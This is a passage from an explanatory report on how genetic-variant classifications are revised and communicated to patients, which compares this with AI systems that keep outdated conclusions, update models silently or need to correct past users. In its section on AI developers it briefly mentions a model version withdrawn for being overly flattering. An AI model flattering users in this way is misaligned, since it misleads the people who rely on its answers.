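| Missing from population databases | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| New in the patient, parents confirmed | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Damaging result in an assay of moderate strength | none | 2 → 2 |
| Prediction software finds damage | none | 1 → 1 |
| **Total** | **6 → 5** | **9 → 8** |
| **Probability** | **90% → 81%** | **98.8% → 97.5%** |
| **Label** | **Likely pathogenic → VUS** | **Likely pathogenic → likely pathogenic** |

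Variant A becomes a VUS and Variant B keeps its label, although both lost the same point. Leaving both labels unchanged would overstate the evidence for A. Downgrading every variant classified using the criterion would withdraw a well-supported result for B, and the family carrying B might stop useful heart checks.

Subtracting the points for withdrawn evidence doesn't always give the correct total, because removing one piece of evidence can make another count. Under the guidance that Shin and colleagues applied, family evidence adds nothing when a patient's symptoms already earn 5 points. A variant might have 5 points for symptoms, 3 for other evidence, and three affected relatives who carry it. If the diagnosis of Marfan syndrome turns out to be wrong, subtracting 5 points leaves 3, which is a VUS. But if the relatives' illness is still consistent with the gene, each relative can now contribute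 1 point, so the correct total is 6 and the variant stays likely pathogenic. When one woman's symptoms did not meet the criteria, Shin and colleagues counted her five affected relatives instead, which gave 5 points.

### Truth maintenance, an older design

AI researchers worked on this problem decades before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores each conclusion together with the reasons for it. When somebody withdraws a fact, the program looks up the conclusions that relied on it and keeps only those that have another valid reason.

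Suppose such a program is given the facts that Anne is blue and kind, and the rules that blue people are quiet and kind people are quiet. It derives that Anne is quiet. If somebody withdraws "Anne is blue", the conclusion still holds because Anne is kind. If "Anne is kind" is withdrawn too, the program no longer derives that Anne is quiet, but it doesn't derive that she isn't. Similarly, a variant that loses its supporting evidence is reclassified as uncertain rather than benign.

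A truth maintenance system needs all its facts and reasons in a form that a program can process, and ordinary prose is hard to put into that form. A language model accepts prose but normally keeps no separate list of reasons. When a user withdraws a fact during a conversation, the fact and the model's earlier answer remain in the text that the model uses to produce its next answer, and nothing forces the model to recompute its conclusion.

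### Ten models lose a reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how models respond when a user withdraws information. In their simplest task, three candidates have scores and one also has priority. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. After the model answers, the user withdraws the priority and the model answers again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where the candidate who had priority also has the highest score, and change in the other half.

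All ten models had openly available weights, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. They answered every initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same because one of the two reasons for it still held.

Park and colleagues reran the test with a short written explanation before each second answer, and added three harder tasks. The table shows average accuracy for direct answers before the arrow and for step-by-step answers after it.

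| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should change | Answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a candidate | 100% | 93.1% → 91.8% | 46.7% → 74.5% |
| Track where a person is | 76.1% | 56.4% → 80.1% | 64.5% → 79.8% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 81.3% → 80.9% | 30.9% → 53.5% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 42.3% → 58.4% | 28.6% → 41.2% |

Writing out the reasoning helped a great deal, but on the simplest task the models still abandoned a quarter of the answers they should have kept. The results on the two sets of logic problems are harder to interpret because the models often failed the problems before anyone withdrew any evidence, and whenever the answer should change, the right new answer was "Unknown". A model that switched to "Unknown" after any withdrawal would do well on those cases without checking the remaining evidence. In the location task, models answering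 directly did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same, so they don't drop answers automatically on every task.

Some errors in the candidate task may come from misreading the instruction. In a few written explanations, the model seemed to treat a candidate who had lost priority as eliminated. Accuracy also varied widely between models. When the answer should have stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B was right 91.1% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-14B was right only 17.1% of the time.

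Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. Fine-tuning, meaning extra training on examples of the task, worked far better. After fine-tuning on the candidate task, five models scored between 98.8% and 99.9% when the answer should stay the same, and they did not get worse when it should change.

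But the right answer after a withdrawal in that task is always the highest-scoring candidate, so the models could have learned to choose that candidate without reconsidering the evidence. On the other three tasks, the same training raised accuracy by an average of only 2.0 to 6.0 points in the cases where the answer should stay the same.

Park and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models, and a current one might well handle three candidates. Still, the results are a reason to use a program for the recalculation when possible, rather than rely on a model's judgement. A few lines of code would solve the candidate task perfectly. An AI system could use a language model to extract and grade the evidence and a fixed formula to work out the conclusion, as the OtoVCE system does for hearing-loss variants.

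### When nobody announces the change

In those experiments the user said exactly which fact to withdraw. Personal assistants that remember earlier conversations rarely get such clear notice. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never takes back the remark about cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute shouldn't suggest the bike.

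The benchmark has 400 scenarios of this kind, hidden in long conversation histories, with three questions about each. One is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. Another is based on the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan, where the right answer depends on the new situation.

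The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When new information concerned the same fact as the old memory, such as where the user lives, Gemini identified the memory as outdated 92% of the time if asked directly. If the question assumed the old fact was still true, Gemini rejected that assumption only 30% of the time. When the new information indirectly affected a different fact, as with the leg and the bike, these figures fell to 69% and 14%.

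Adding memory software often didn't help. One such product, LightMem, retrieved the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases when given new information, but judged that only 3.3% of those memories needed an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that makes this decision as soon as new information arrives. It marks each affected memory as current, outdated, replaced or unknown, and also searches for memories that might be affected indirectly. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, the prototype raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

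The prototype's gains came mostly from the direct questions and the false assumptions. On ordinary requests, which are closest to real use, it scored 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. Some of the benchmark's "correct" inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who once lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The answer marked correct is that the user has moved, but the user might only be on holiday.

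*PACMI* (2026) proposes a method for AI agents that is closer to truth maintenance. The method tracks where each memory came from and which others depend on it, so that a change to one memory can prompt a review of those that depend on it. It keeps outdated memories as history, much as ClinVar keeps earlier versions of a classification.

### Answers built on retracted papers

Journals sometimes retract articles because of serious errors or misconduct. A laboratory that relied on a retracted article can search its evidence records for it and recalculate the affected classifications, but a language model trained on the article has no such records to search.

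*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three openly available models, without internet access, on 161 widely discussed articles that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Each model was given the articles' titles and abstracts and asked whether journals had retracted them. The models wrongly answered "no" for 82%, 84% and 88% of the articles. None of the three identified the retraction for 125 articles, so asking several models would have helped little. When a model did identify a retraction, its explanation was often wrong.

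The models often replied that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, so some may have tried to answer from the supplied text alone. False alarms were rare. Thelwall gave the models the full text of articles from a set of 34,070, almost all still valid, and found only 55 false alarms. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the practical result, in which a small model confidently repeats a claim without properly accounting for its later retraction.

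A model with web search can check whether an article has been retracted, but it might not do so. It would be more reliable to have a program regularly compare the sources in an AI system's evidence records with a list of retracted articles. Each match would trigger a recalculation, which might change the answer.

### Model updates as changes of rule

An AI system's answer can also change when the evidence hasn't, because the developer has replaced or adjusted the model. Suppose a user asks in March whether a medicine interacts with grapefruit juice and gets "yes, 90%", then asks again in June and gets "probably not, 30%". The user can't tell whether the answer changed because of a new study or a change to the model.

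*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on industrial control systems, warns that models running on a provider's servers may change without notice. It recommends recording the model's version with every decision and replaying a fixed set of recorded cases after each update. If the version and sources were recorded, the user could at least see that only the model had changed.

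An update may be unsafe even if it raises the average score. If the old version answers 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 880, the new version might have fixed 70 wrong answers and introduced 40 new errors. Anyone rerunning the test should review those 40 errors separately, especially if they cluster in one subject.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,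 note that some modifications still require a new application.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it performed no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

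These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024. They also suit software with a narrow output better than a model that answers open questions, since a manufacturer can't set a sensitivity target for every possible conversation. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests after modifying such a device. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't a medical device would also fall outside the FDA's device rules.

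Approving an update doesn't identify the people whose answers from the old version would now be different. A genetics laboratory can find them by applying the new rules to its stored records. An AI developer would have to run the new model on past questions, which is possible only if it kept them.

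## Telling people that an earlier result has changed

A laboratory that reclassifies a variant usually sends an amended report to the clinician who ordered the test rather than contacting patients directly. The clinician has to read the report, update the medical record, decide whether the patient's care should change, and contact the patient. The patient may then have to tell relatives who made decisions based on the old result.

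The news can get lost at any of these steps. *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants identified in a national-level review* reports a survey of Australian cancer genetics centres. Only four of nine respondents said that laboratories routinely told them when an existing patient's VUS became pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and three said the same about changes towards benign.

A long delay makes the later steps harder, since the patient may have moved by then. *Variant reclassification and recontact research* (Thummala, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies and found that reclassification took 590 days on average, ranging from 13 days to 20 years.

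The people who need to know may not be in contact with each other. *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making* describes three children with adrenoleukodystrophy, a disease that can damage the brain and adrenal glands. All three had the same VUS and had been conceived with eggs from the same donor. After one child died at age five, the clinic notified the other two families, and doctors treated both children.

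### Three parties share the job

*Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (David, Best and colleagues, 2019) sets out ACMG's voluntary guidance. The guidance divides responsibility among the laboratory, the clinician who ordered the test and the patient, and acknowledges difficulties for each.

| | What ACMG asks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tell the ordering clinician about a reclassification | Laboratories have no agreed schedule for reviewing variants |
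| Clinician | Warn the patient before the test that the result may change, and make reasonable efforts to pass on an update | Appointments are short, and record systems often can't exchange data |
| Patient | Keep contact details current, report new illness in the family, and ask for updates at times such as before a pregnancy | Patients may not know when to ask, or may face language and literacy barriers |

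David and colleagues see an ethical obligation to at least try to reach the patient if the new result could meaningfully change medical care, but they found no clear legal duty to do so. Clinicians should also tell patients that they can't promise to pass on a revised result unless the patient asks. This is honest, but it leaves much of the follow-up to patients, who are the least likely to know that a result has changed.

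*Imprecision medicine* (2025) shows how this arrangement worked for 5,158 patients at two American centres between 2015 and 2024. At least 1.6% of the variant classifications used in their care were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 cases, the testing laboratory had updated its own ClinVar entry but nobody had told the patient.

Those 26 cases are the clearest failures, because the laboratory had already reviewed the evidence and published its new conclusion. Some of the other mismatches might be disagreements between laboratories. But the comparison could not detect an outdated label if nobody had submitted a newer one to ClinVar. Both centres also had specialist genetics clinics, so patients whose tests were ordered elsewhere may fare worse.

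Andrew Stergachis, the study's corresponding author, said in the Brotman Baty Institute's *'Imprecision Medicine:' New Study Reveals Critical Gaps in How Patients are Informed* that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility." The ACMG guidance assigns each party a task, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking that the message arrived.

### Is there a duty to recontact?

The European Society of Human Genetics reached a similar position at about the same time. In *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*, Carrieri, Howard and colleagues (2018) describe recontact as a professional responsibility that laboratories, clinicians and patients share. They avoid the word "duty" because it suggests that patients could sue if they were not recontacted.

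The main argument for recontact is that new information can change a patient's treatment, plans for children or understanding of an illness in the family. Patients interviewed in the UK tended to see recontact as a sign of good care. Many of the 20 American patients interviewed for *Not Forgotten* (Gupta, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly took the update as evidence of ongoing care, although they also wanted better timing and more explanation. All 20 had received their update, so the interviews can't show how people feel when they discover that nobody told them.

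However, an unexpected call can revive a painful period of someone's life, affect their insurance, or override an earlier wish not to know. Finding former patients also takes staff time that could go to new ones. Leaving patients to ask for updates would save some of that time, but Carrieri and colleagues warn that it would favour people with more education, money and confidence. In a Dutch study they cite, almost 90% of parents of children with intellectual disability thought patients should not be responsible for starting the process.

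The law partly depends on what clinicians already do. In England and Wales, courts judge a clinician's conduct against the practice of a responsible body of professionals. Carrieri and colleagues thought a legal duty to recontact patients was unlikely because practice was so inconsistent, but a duty could arise if recontact became standard. Some clinicians feared liability whether they contacted patients or not. Norway's privacy rules prevented clinics from contacting former patients at all.

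It helps to separate the duty to look for changes from the duty to report them. Under European guidelines from 2015, which Carrieri and colleagues quote, laboratories are not expected to reanalyse all their old data, but a laboratory that does reclassify a variant should issue new reports and contact the referring clinicians. This distinction seems sensible because repeatedly reviewing every variant would be a large, open-ended task, while a laboratory that has just reclassified one has already done most of the scientific work.

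The *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer* also recommend telling other relevant laboratories about a change that is likely to affect care, especially if the evidence isn't public.

### Portals, letters and phone calls

Many hospitals have an online portal where patients can read their results. *Electronic Patient Portals as a Modality for Returning Reclassified Genetic Test Results* followed 801 patients with reclassified variants in cancer genes to see how many the portal reached.

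| | Patients | Share of all 801 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an active portal account | 551 | 69% |
| Received a portal message about the change | 302 | 38% |
| Read the message | 244 | 30% |

Half of those who read the message did so within 3.6 hours, so a portal can work quickly. But 249 patients with an active account received no portal message, and another 250 had no active account. Some may have heard by phone or letter. Hispanic patients were less likely than others to have an active account, so relying on the portal alone could add to existing inequalities.

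Only one of the 308 results sent through the portal called for a change in care. The study therefore supports using portals for news such as "your uncertain variant is harmless", but offers almost no evidence about using them for a result that might lead to surgery.

People who open a message about a changed result may still misunderstand it. Carrieri and colleagues describe a Dutch group of more than 40 patients who received a letter about a reclassified heart-disease variant. Most of the reclassifications in the project were from likely pathogenic to uncertain. The letter invited questions, but nobody asked any. All ten patients interviewed felt sufficiently informed, yet some had drawn wrong conclusions about what the change meant for their relatives.

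Phone calls get more people to act than letters do. When Dutch clinicians offered new tests to families of children with intellectual disability, about 36% of those they phoned made an appointment, compared with 4% of those they wrote to. The callers could answer questions and book the appointment immediately.

*Developing the MyCancerGene Digital Health Portal to Improve Patients' Understanding of Germline Cancer Genetic Test Results* describes portal messages that tell patients their uncertain result has changed, but not how. Patients can then log in to read the new result or arrange to speak to a genetic counsellor. But staff had to write each update and programmers had to add it to the portal, which would be slow for thousands of patients.

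### Williams v. Quest Diagnostics

An American lawsuit shows how a result can get lost even before a laboratory changes it. Amy Williams's son began having seizures in December 2005, when he was four months old. His neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy usually caused by variants in the *SCN1A* gene. The neurologist still prescribed carbamazepine, which doctors normally avoid in Dravet syndrome, because two other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain.

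A geneticist in Atlanta ordered an *SCN1A* test from Athena Diagnostics, a laboratory that Quest Diagnostics later bought. Athena's June 2007 report listed a VUS and strongly recommended testing both parents, which Athena offered to do free of charge, as the federal judge Margaret Seymour (2018) recounts in *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc*.

Athena faxed and mailed the report to the geneticist, who later could not remember reading it. A colleague who saw the boy after the report arrived said she had never seen it, and the neurologist had no copy in his file. By then the boy's doctors were treating him for a suspected mitochondrial disease, a disorder of the cell's energy supply. He died after a seizure in January 2008, aged two.

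Athena's internal list classified his variant as disease-associated by April 2009, but the laboratory did not send an amended report. In September 2014 Williams wanted genetic testing before considering another pregnancy, so a genetic counsellor requested the old report and asked Athena to review it. Athena issued a revised report in January 2015, almost six years after the change on its internal list. The information came too late for the boy's doctors to use, but his mother could still use it.

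Williams sued in 2016. South Carolina gives patients at most six years to sue for medical malpractice, so it mattered whether a laboratory counts as a health care provider. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc.*, the state's Supreme Court ruled four to one that a laboratory does count when it tests for an existing disease at a doctor's request. The justices left the federal court to decide whether the time limit applied. Judge Seymour then allowed the negligence claims to continue, to find out whether the label had come from scientific judgement or from a clerical error, which would not be malpractice.

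In *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), Seymour ruled for the laboratory without a trial. She found no evidence that the neurologist had received the 2007 report, so its label could not have affected his treatment. She also found that no reasonable jury could conclude that Athena was wrong to call the variant uncertain, or that the label had been a clerical error.

Williams's expert pointed out that the evidence cited on Athena's 2009 list, including an article that Athena's own staff had co-written, already existed when the laboratory tested the boy. The laboratory's expert replied that only one earlier patient was known to have the variant, and that nobody had confirmed that patient's paternity. Without that confirmation, a variant that appears to be new in a child may have come from a biological father who wasn't tested. Athena's laboratory director testified that a 2010 article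 supplied the missing confirmation, but that doesn't explain why the internal list had changed a year earlier.

The case did not settle whether a laboratory must tell anyone when it reclassifies a variant. Federal rules require a laboratory that finds an error in a reported result to promptly notify whoever ordered the test. Athena's side argued that the 2007 report contained no error, because "uncertain" had been the right answer at the time. Seymour did not need to decide whether a later reclassification counts as an error, since patients can't sue under those rules. The laboratory's expert also testified that issuing a revised report only on request was within accepted practice.

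An automatic notice in 2009 would have come too late to save the boy. A system that flagged unread reports might have alerted his doctors in 2007, and they could have asked for the parental tests. Nobody knows whether the results would have changed his treatment in time.

### Which changes to report first

Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to update reports whenever a classification changes. They suggest an order of priority for laboratories that can't update every report.

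| Priority | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | A firm result becomes uncertain or reverses | Likely pathogenic to VUS |
| Second | An uncertain result becomes firm | VUS to likely pathogenic, or VUS to benign |
| Last | A firm result moves within its category | Likely pathogenic to pathogenic |

Telling people about changes to firm results takes priority because these changes are rare and unexpected. The patient may already have had surgery, or a relative may have stopped having check-ups after testing negative for the variant. Someone with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), by contrast, should at least know that the result might change.

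Most reclassified VUSs move towards benign, so a laboratory that handled the second group in date order could delay the few urgent upgrades while it sent many reassuring letters. Reporting the upgrades first would be better for patients.

Dividing VUS into subclasses adds more possible changes in classification. Mighton and colleagues would generally prioritize a move between VUS-low and VUS-high over one between likely pathogenic and pathogenic. The people they surveyed disagreed about whether laboratories should report either kind of change.

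### What AI developers have to tell past users

A person who acted on a wrong AI answer is like a patient with an outdated report, but has no clinician to pass on the correction. No major chatbot provider seems to have a routine system for telling past users that a particular answer was wrong. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it explained the problem in posts on its website. Posts like these reach people who follow news about the company, but may miss those who acted on the model's bad advice.

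Developers can contact users individually, as OpenAI did in March 2023 when it notified ChatGPT subscribers that a software bug might have exposed their payment details. But it is much easier to identify the accounts affected by a data leak than to work out who received a wrong answer.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a recall rule for AI systems. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. A hospital would learn that its software was faulty, but Article 20 does not require anyone to trace the patients affected by the software's earlier outputs. Most everyday chatbot answers also fall outside the high-risk category.

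Rules for medical devices go further. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to report a correction or removal to the FDA within 10 working days if they made it to reduce a risk to health. The FDA's definition of a correction can include monitoring patients, so a correction may involve people who have already used the device. In the European Union, manufacturers send users a "field safety notice" that explains the problem and what to do. These rules, like the FDA's rules on updates, usually don't cover a general-purpose chatbot.

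The European Union's general product safety rules are more direct, requiring a company that recalls a consumer product for safety reasons to notify all the affected customers it can identify. A genetics laboratory with a well-run recontact system would do something similar. It is less clear whether a wrong paragraph from a chatbot could ever count as an unsafe product.

### A chatbot that corrects its own mistake

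A developer that sent corrections would have to decide who should deliver them. Sen and Lee (2026) tested this in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed.

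After more small talk, one group received a correction from Drew, another from a web page, and the third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise from 1 to 7. They also rated their belief in the false claim before and after the correction.

| Source of correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
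| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 points |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 points |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 points |

Drew's ratings were about 0.8 points higher when Drew made the correction. The differences in belief were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out modest ones. The reported statistics imply that the main comparisons included only 102 people.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. The experiment can't quite show that, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. Self-correction may have prevented a loss of trust, restored some of the lost trust, or raised trust above its original level.

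It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. One participant thought the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." But the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, so Drew had learned nothing. A developer could use the same effect to make an unreliable chatbot seem dependable. All three methods did reduce belief in the false claim, which is the more important result for users.

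In the experiment, the correction came within minutes, while the person was still in the conversation. A real correction might come months later, after the user had acted on the answer or stopped using the chatbot. A message inside the chatbot would then reach only people who came back. A developer could put the correction in the original conversation and also email the user, similar to how a hospital can combine a portal message with a phone call.

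### Finding everyone who relied on an answer

AI answers have no standard names to search for, so a developer would have to search for a mistake by its meaning. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has been calling a dangerous drug combination safe, and that 400 of 10 million stored conversations contain the mistake. A program that finds 95% of the affected conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 380 affected conversations and about 10,000 unaffected ones.

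Even at that accuracy, the program would flag about 10,000 unaffected conversations along with the 380 affected ones. If the developer notified the users in all the flagged conversations, about 96% of the warnings would go to people who had never received the wrong answer. Searching first for conversations that mention both drugs would remove most of the false alarms. Even then, the developer would not know who had followed the advice, ignored it, or passed it on to a relative.

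The search also depends on old conversations that many users would prefer the developer to delete. The developer may be unable to contact someone who used the chatbot without an account. A notice can also reveal private information, for example if a message about HIV medication appears on a shared phone. MyCancerGene notifies patients that a result has changed but shows the details only after they log in, and the same approach would help here. Developers could also let users choose, when they receive an important answer, whether to have it stored for future corrections.

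People would stop reading notices if they received too many. ACMG's order of priority would help, because an answer that changed from "safe" to "dangerous" matters far more than one whose confidence rose from 92% to 97%. But a developer, unlike a laboratory, may not know whether an answer concerns someone's health, since a question about a drug could come from a patient or a novelist. When in doubt, it would be safer to decide whether to send a notice by considering the harm the old answer could do.

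Checking that the old answer was wrong, finding the right users and answering their questions costs much more than sending an automated message. Laboratories have the same problem, and Mighton and colleagues suggest that payment for reviewing variants and recontacting patients would make both more consistent. An AI developer could include the cost in its subscription price, but it would have little commercial reason to do so if its competitors did not.

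Liability may discourage developers from looking for old mistakes. In the Williams case, Athena's internal lists became evidence against it, and a developer that searched its logs for errors would create similar documents. A law could require notices without treating them as admissions of fault. The notice should still say whether the answer was wrong when the system gave it or became outdated because of later evidence. If it was wrong from the start, the user has a reason to check the system's other answers from the same period.

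## Checking old labels against what was learned later

Thousands of reclassifications taken together can test how accurate the original labels were. "Likely pathogenic" means a variant has a more than 90% probability of being pathogenic. To check whether laboratories meet that standard, someone has to follow up on the variants they once called likely pathogenic and count how many turned out to be pathogenic.

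### What happened to 796 labels

Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, followed ClinVar classifications made between January 2016 and July 2019. They started in 2016 so that most of the labels would follow the 2015 standards. Laboratories changed 796 of the 36,808 likely pathogenic entries, or 2.2%, the highest rate of any tier. They moved 625 up to pathogenic, 165 down to uncertain, four to likely benign and two to benign.

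The 165 variants that dropped to "uncertain" make the label's accuracy hard to calculate, because their original classification was neither confirmed nor refuted. Harrison and Rehm calculated the accuracy in three ways.

The first calculation counts only variants that became pathogenic or benign, which gives 625/627, or 99.7%. It assumes that these variants are typical of those still without a final label. The second also counts the four likely benign variants as errors, which gives 625/631, or 99.1%. It assumes that "likely benign" is close to final, and in the same data only four of 140,779 likely benign entries moved to likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

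The third calculation estimates how the 165 will eventually be classified. Laboratories had reclassified 2,584 other VUSs, 657 of them (25.4%) towards pathogenic. If the 165 divide in the same way, 42 will turn out pathogenic and 123 benign, so the accuracy is (625 + 42)/796, or 83.8%. Harrison and Rehm call this a worst case for the available data, because a variant recently classified as likely pathogenic probably has more evidence behind it than an ordinary VUS. Counting all 165 as errors would give 78.5%.

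But many variants would move to "uncertain" even if the original labels were perfectly calibrated. A variant with 6 points has a 90% probability of being pathogenic. With 4 more points it would be classified as pathogenic (99.4%), and with 1 fewer it would be classified as a variant of uncertain significance (81%). Suppose a laboratory reviews 100 such variants and each one either gains 4 points or loses 1. If the original 90% was right, the average probability after the review should still be 90%, which requires about 49 upgrades and 51 downgrades.

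The same distances make the results of the first two calculations look better than they are. The variant with 6 points needs 4 more to become pathogenic but must lose 7 to become likely benign, so a wrongly labeled variant can stay in the uncertain tier for years while a correctly labeled one reaches its final tier.

Accuracy also varied by type of variant and by gene set. Among reclassified variants expected to abolish a gene's product, 88.7% moved up, compared with 71.1% of missense variants. In a set of cancer genes, 89.9% of reclassified variants moved up, compared with 75.2% in a set of heart genes. The invented heart patient, whose variant alters a heart-muscle protein, therefore has a less secure "likely pathogenic" label than the average suggests.

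### Four laboratories that subdivide the uncertain tier

*Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* followed 151,368 variants at four American laboratories, mostly between 2016 and 2023. Each laboratory had been dividing its VUSs into high, middle and low subclasses for at least ten years, using its own rules. VUS-high variants changed classification most often, at 10.2%. The table covers only variants whose classification changed.

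| Starting subclass | Moved up | Moved down | Odds, down to up | Became likely pathogenic or pathogenic | Became likely benign or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-high | 217 | 302 | 1.4 | 217 | 2 |
| VUS-mid | 316 | 1,902 | 6.0 | 83 | 405 |
| VUS-low | 89 | 804 | 9.0 | 0 | 804 |

Of the 219 VUS-high variants that left the uncertain tier, 217 became likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Distance is again part of the reason, because on the draft SVC v4.0 scale a VUS-high variant needs only 1 or 2 more points to become likely pathogenic but has to lose 5 or 6 to become likely benign. The odds of 1.4 make a VUS-high variant look slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful because they include 302 downgrades, 300 of which were only to a lower uncertain subclass.

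In the four laboratories' data, no VUS-low variant became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, which supports leaving this subclass off some reports. But when Shin and colleagues applied newer rules to *FBN1*, one of their ten VUS-low variants became likely pathogenic. And one variant that those laboratories had classified as VUS-low for a rare single-gene form of diabetes later proved to be a likely risk factor for ordinary type 2 diabetes, a claim the laboratory had not tested.

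The four laboratories' counts also allow a repeat of Harrison and Rehm's calculations. Of 284 likely pathogenic variants whose classification changed, 222 became pathogenic, three became likely benign and 59 became uncertain.

| How to count the changes | ClinVar | Four laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Only final labels (pathogenic or benign) | 99.7% | 100% |
| Likely benign also counts as an error | 99.1% | 98.7% |
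| Variants now uncertain divide like other VUSs | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| Every variant now uncertain counts as an error | 78.5% | 78.2% |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because some of the same variants probably appear in both columns. All four laboratories submit to ClinVar, and the study periods overlap.

The subclasses show how much the third calculation depends on its assumption. Of the 59 variants that became uncertain, 39 moved to VUS-high, 18 to VUS-mid and two to VUS-low. If each group divides in the same proportions as the variants that left that subclass, about 42 of the 59 will turn out pathogenic instead of 12, and the accuracy rises from 82% to 93%. That is probably too generous, because some VUS-high variants first drop to VUS-mid and then continue down. Whether the label meets its 90% standard for these 284 variants therefore depends on the assumption used.

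### One company's 99.9%

Invitae, a commercial genetic-testing company, has reported a still higher figure for the kind of label ClinVar uses. In an interview for The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, Invitae's Yuya Kobayashi said that new data confirmed the company's "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" labels 99.9% of the time. The figure comes from a *JAMA Network Open* study by Kobayashi and colleagues that used eight years of data on more than two million variants.

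Reversals are probably very rare, since Harrison and Rehm also found few of them. But the 99.9% covers both "likely" labels together, and "likely benign" outnumbered "likely pathogenic" by about five to one in the four laboratories' data. At that ratio, the combined figure could be 99.9% even if the error rate for "likely pathogenic" alone were 0.6%, six times the combined rate. Kobayashi also doesn't explain how the study counted likely pathogenic variants that became uncertain, a choice that lowered Harrison and Rehm's figure from 99% to 84%.

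Invitae was also evaluating its own classifications, and it has a commercial interest in the result. It offers clinicians a webinar on its reclassification data on a page that promotes its classification system. *Comparison of The Results of Sponsored Genetic Testing Panels* provides a small outside check, using patients with inherited eye disease. Of 71 classifications that Invitae changed, about eight went from likely pathogenic to pathogenic and none went from likely pathogenic to anything lower. This is weak evidence, because if one in five changes to likely pathogenic classifications were downgrades, eight upgrades in a row would still happen about 17% of the time.

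Kobayashi concludes that if the labels are this accurate, many variants the company calls uncertain must already be past the 90% mark. A label that stands for 90% certainty but is right 99.9% of the time is also miscalibrated. As a result, some patients are told they have a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) when they could have had a usable result.

*The ten year evolution of Sherloc, a points-based framework* reports on the same classification system after it had covered 2.6 million variants. Reversals fell from 13 in 2,909 (0.45%) under an early version to 7 in 61,587 (0.011%) under the latest, although labels from the latest version have had much less time to be proved wrong. A variant's score also strongly predicted whether later changes would be upgrades or downgrades (*r*² = 0.95). A good score should do this, but some of the correlation would appear anyway because a high score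 also puts a variant closer to the "likely pathogenic" threshold.

### Why reviewed variants are a poor sample

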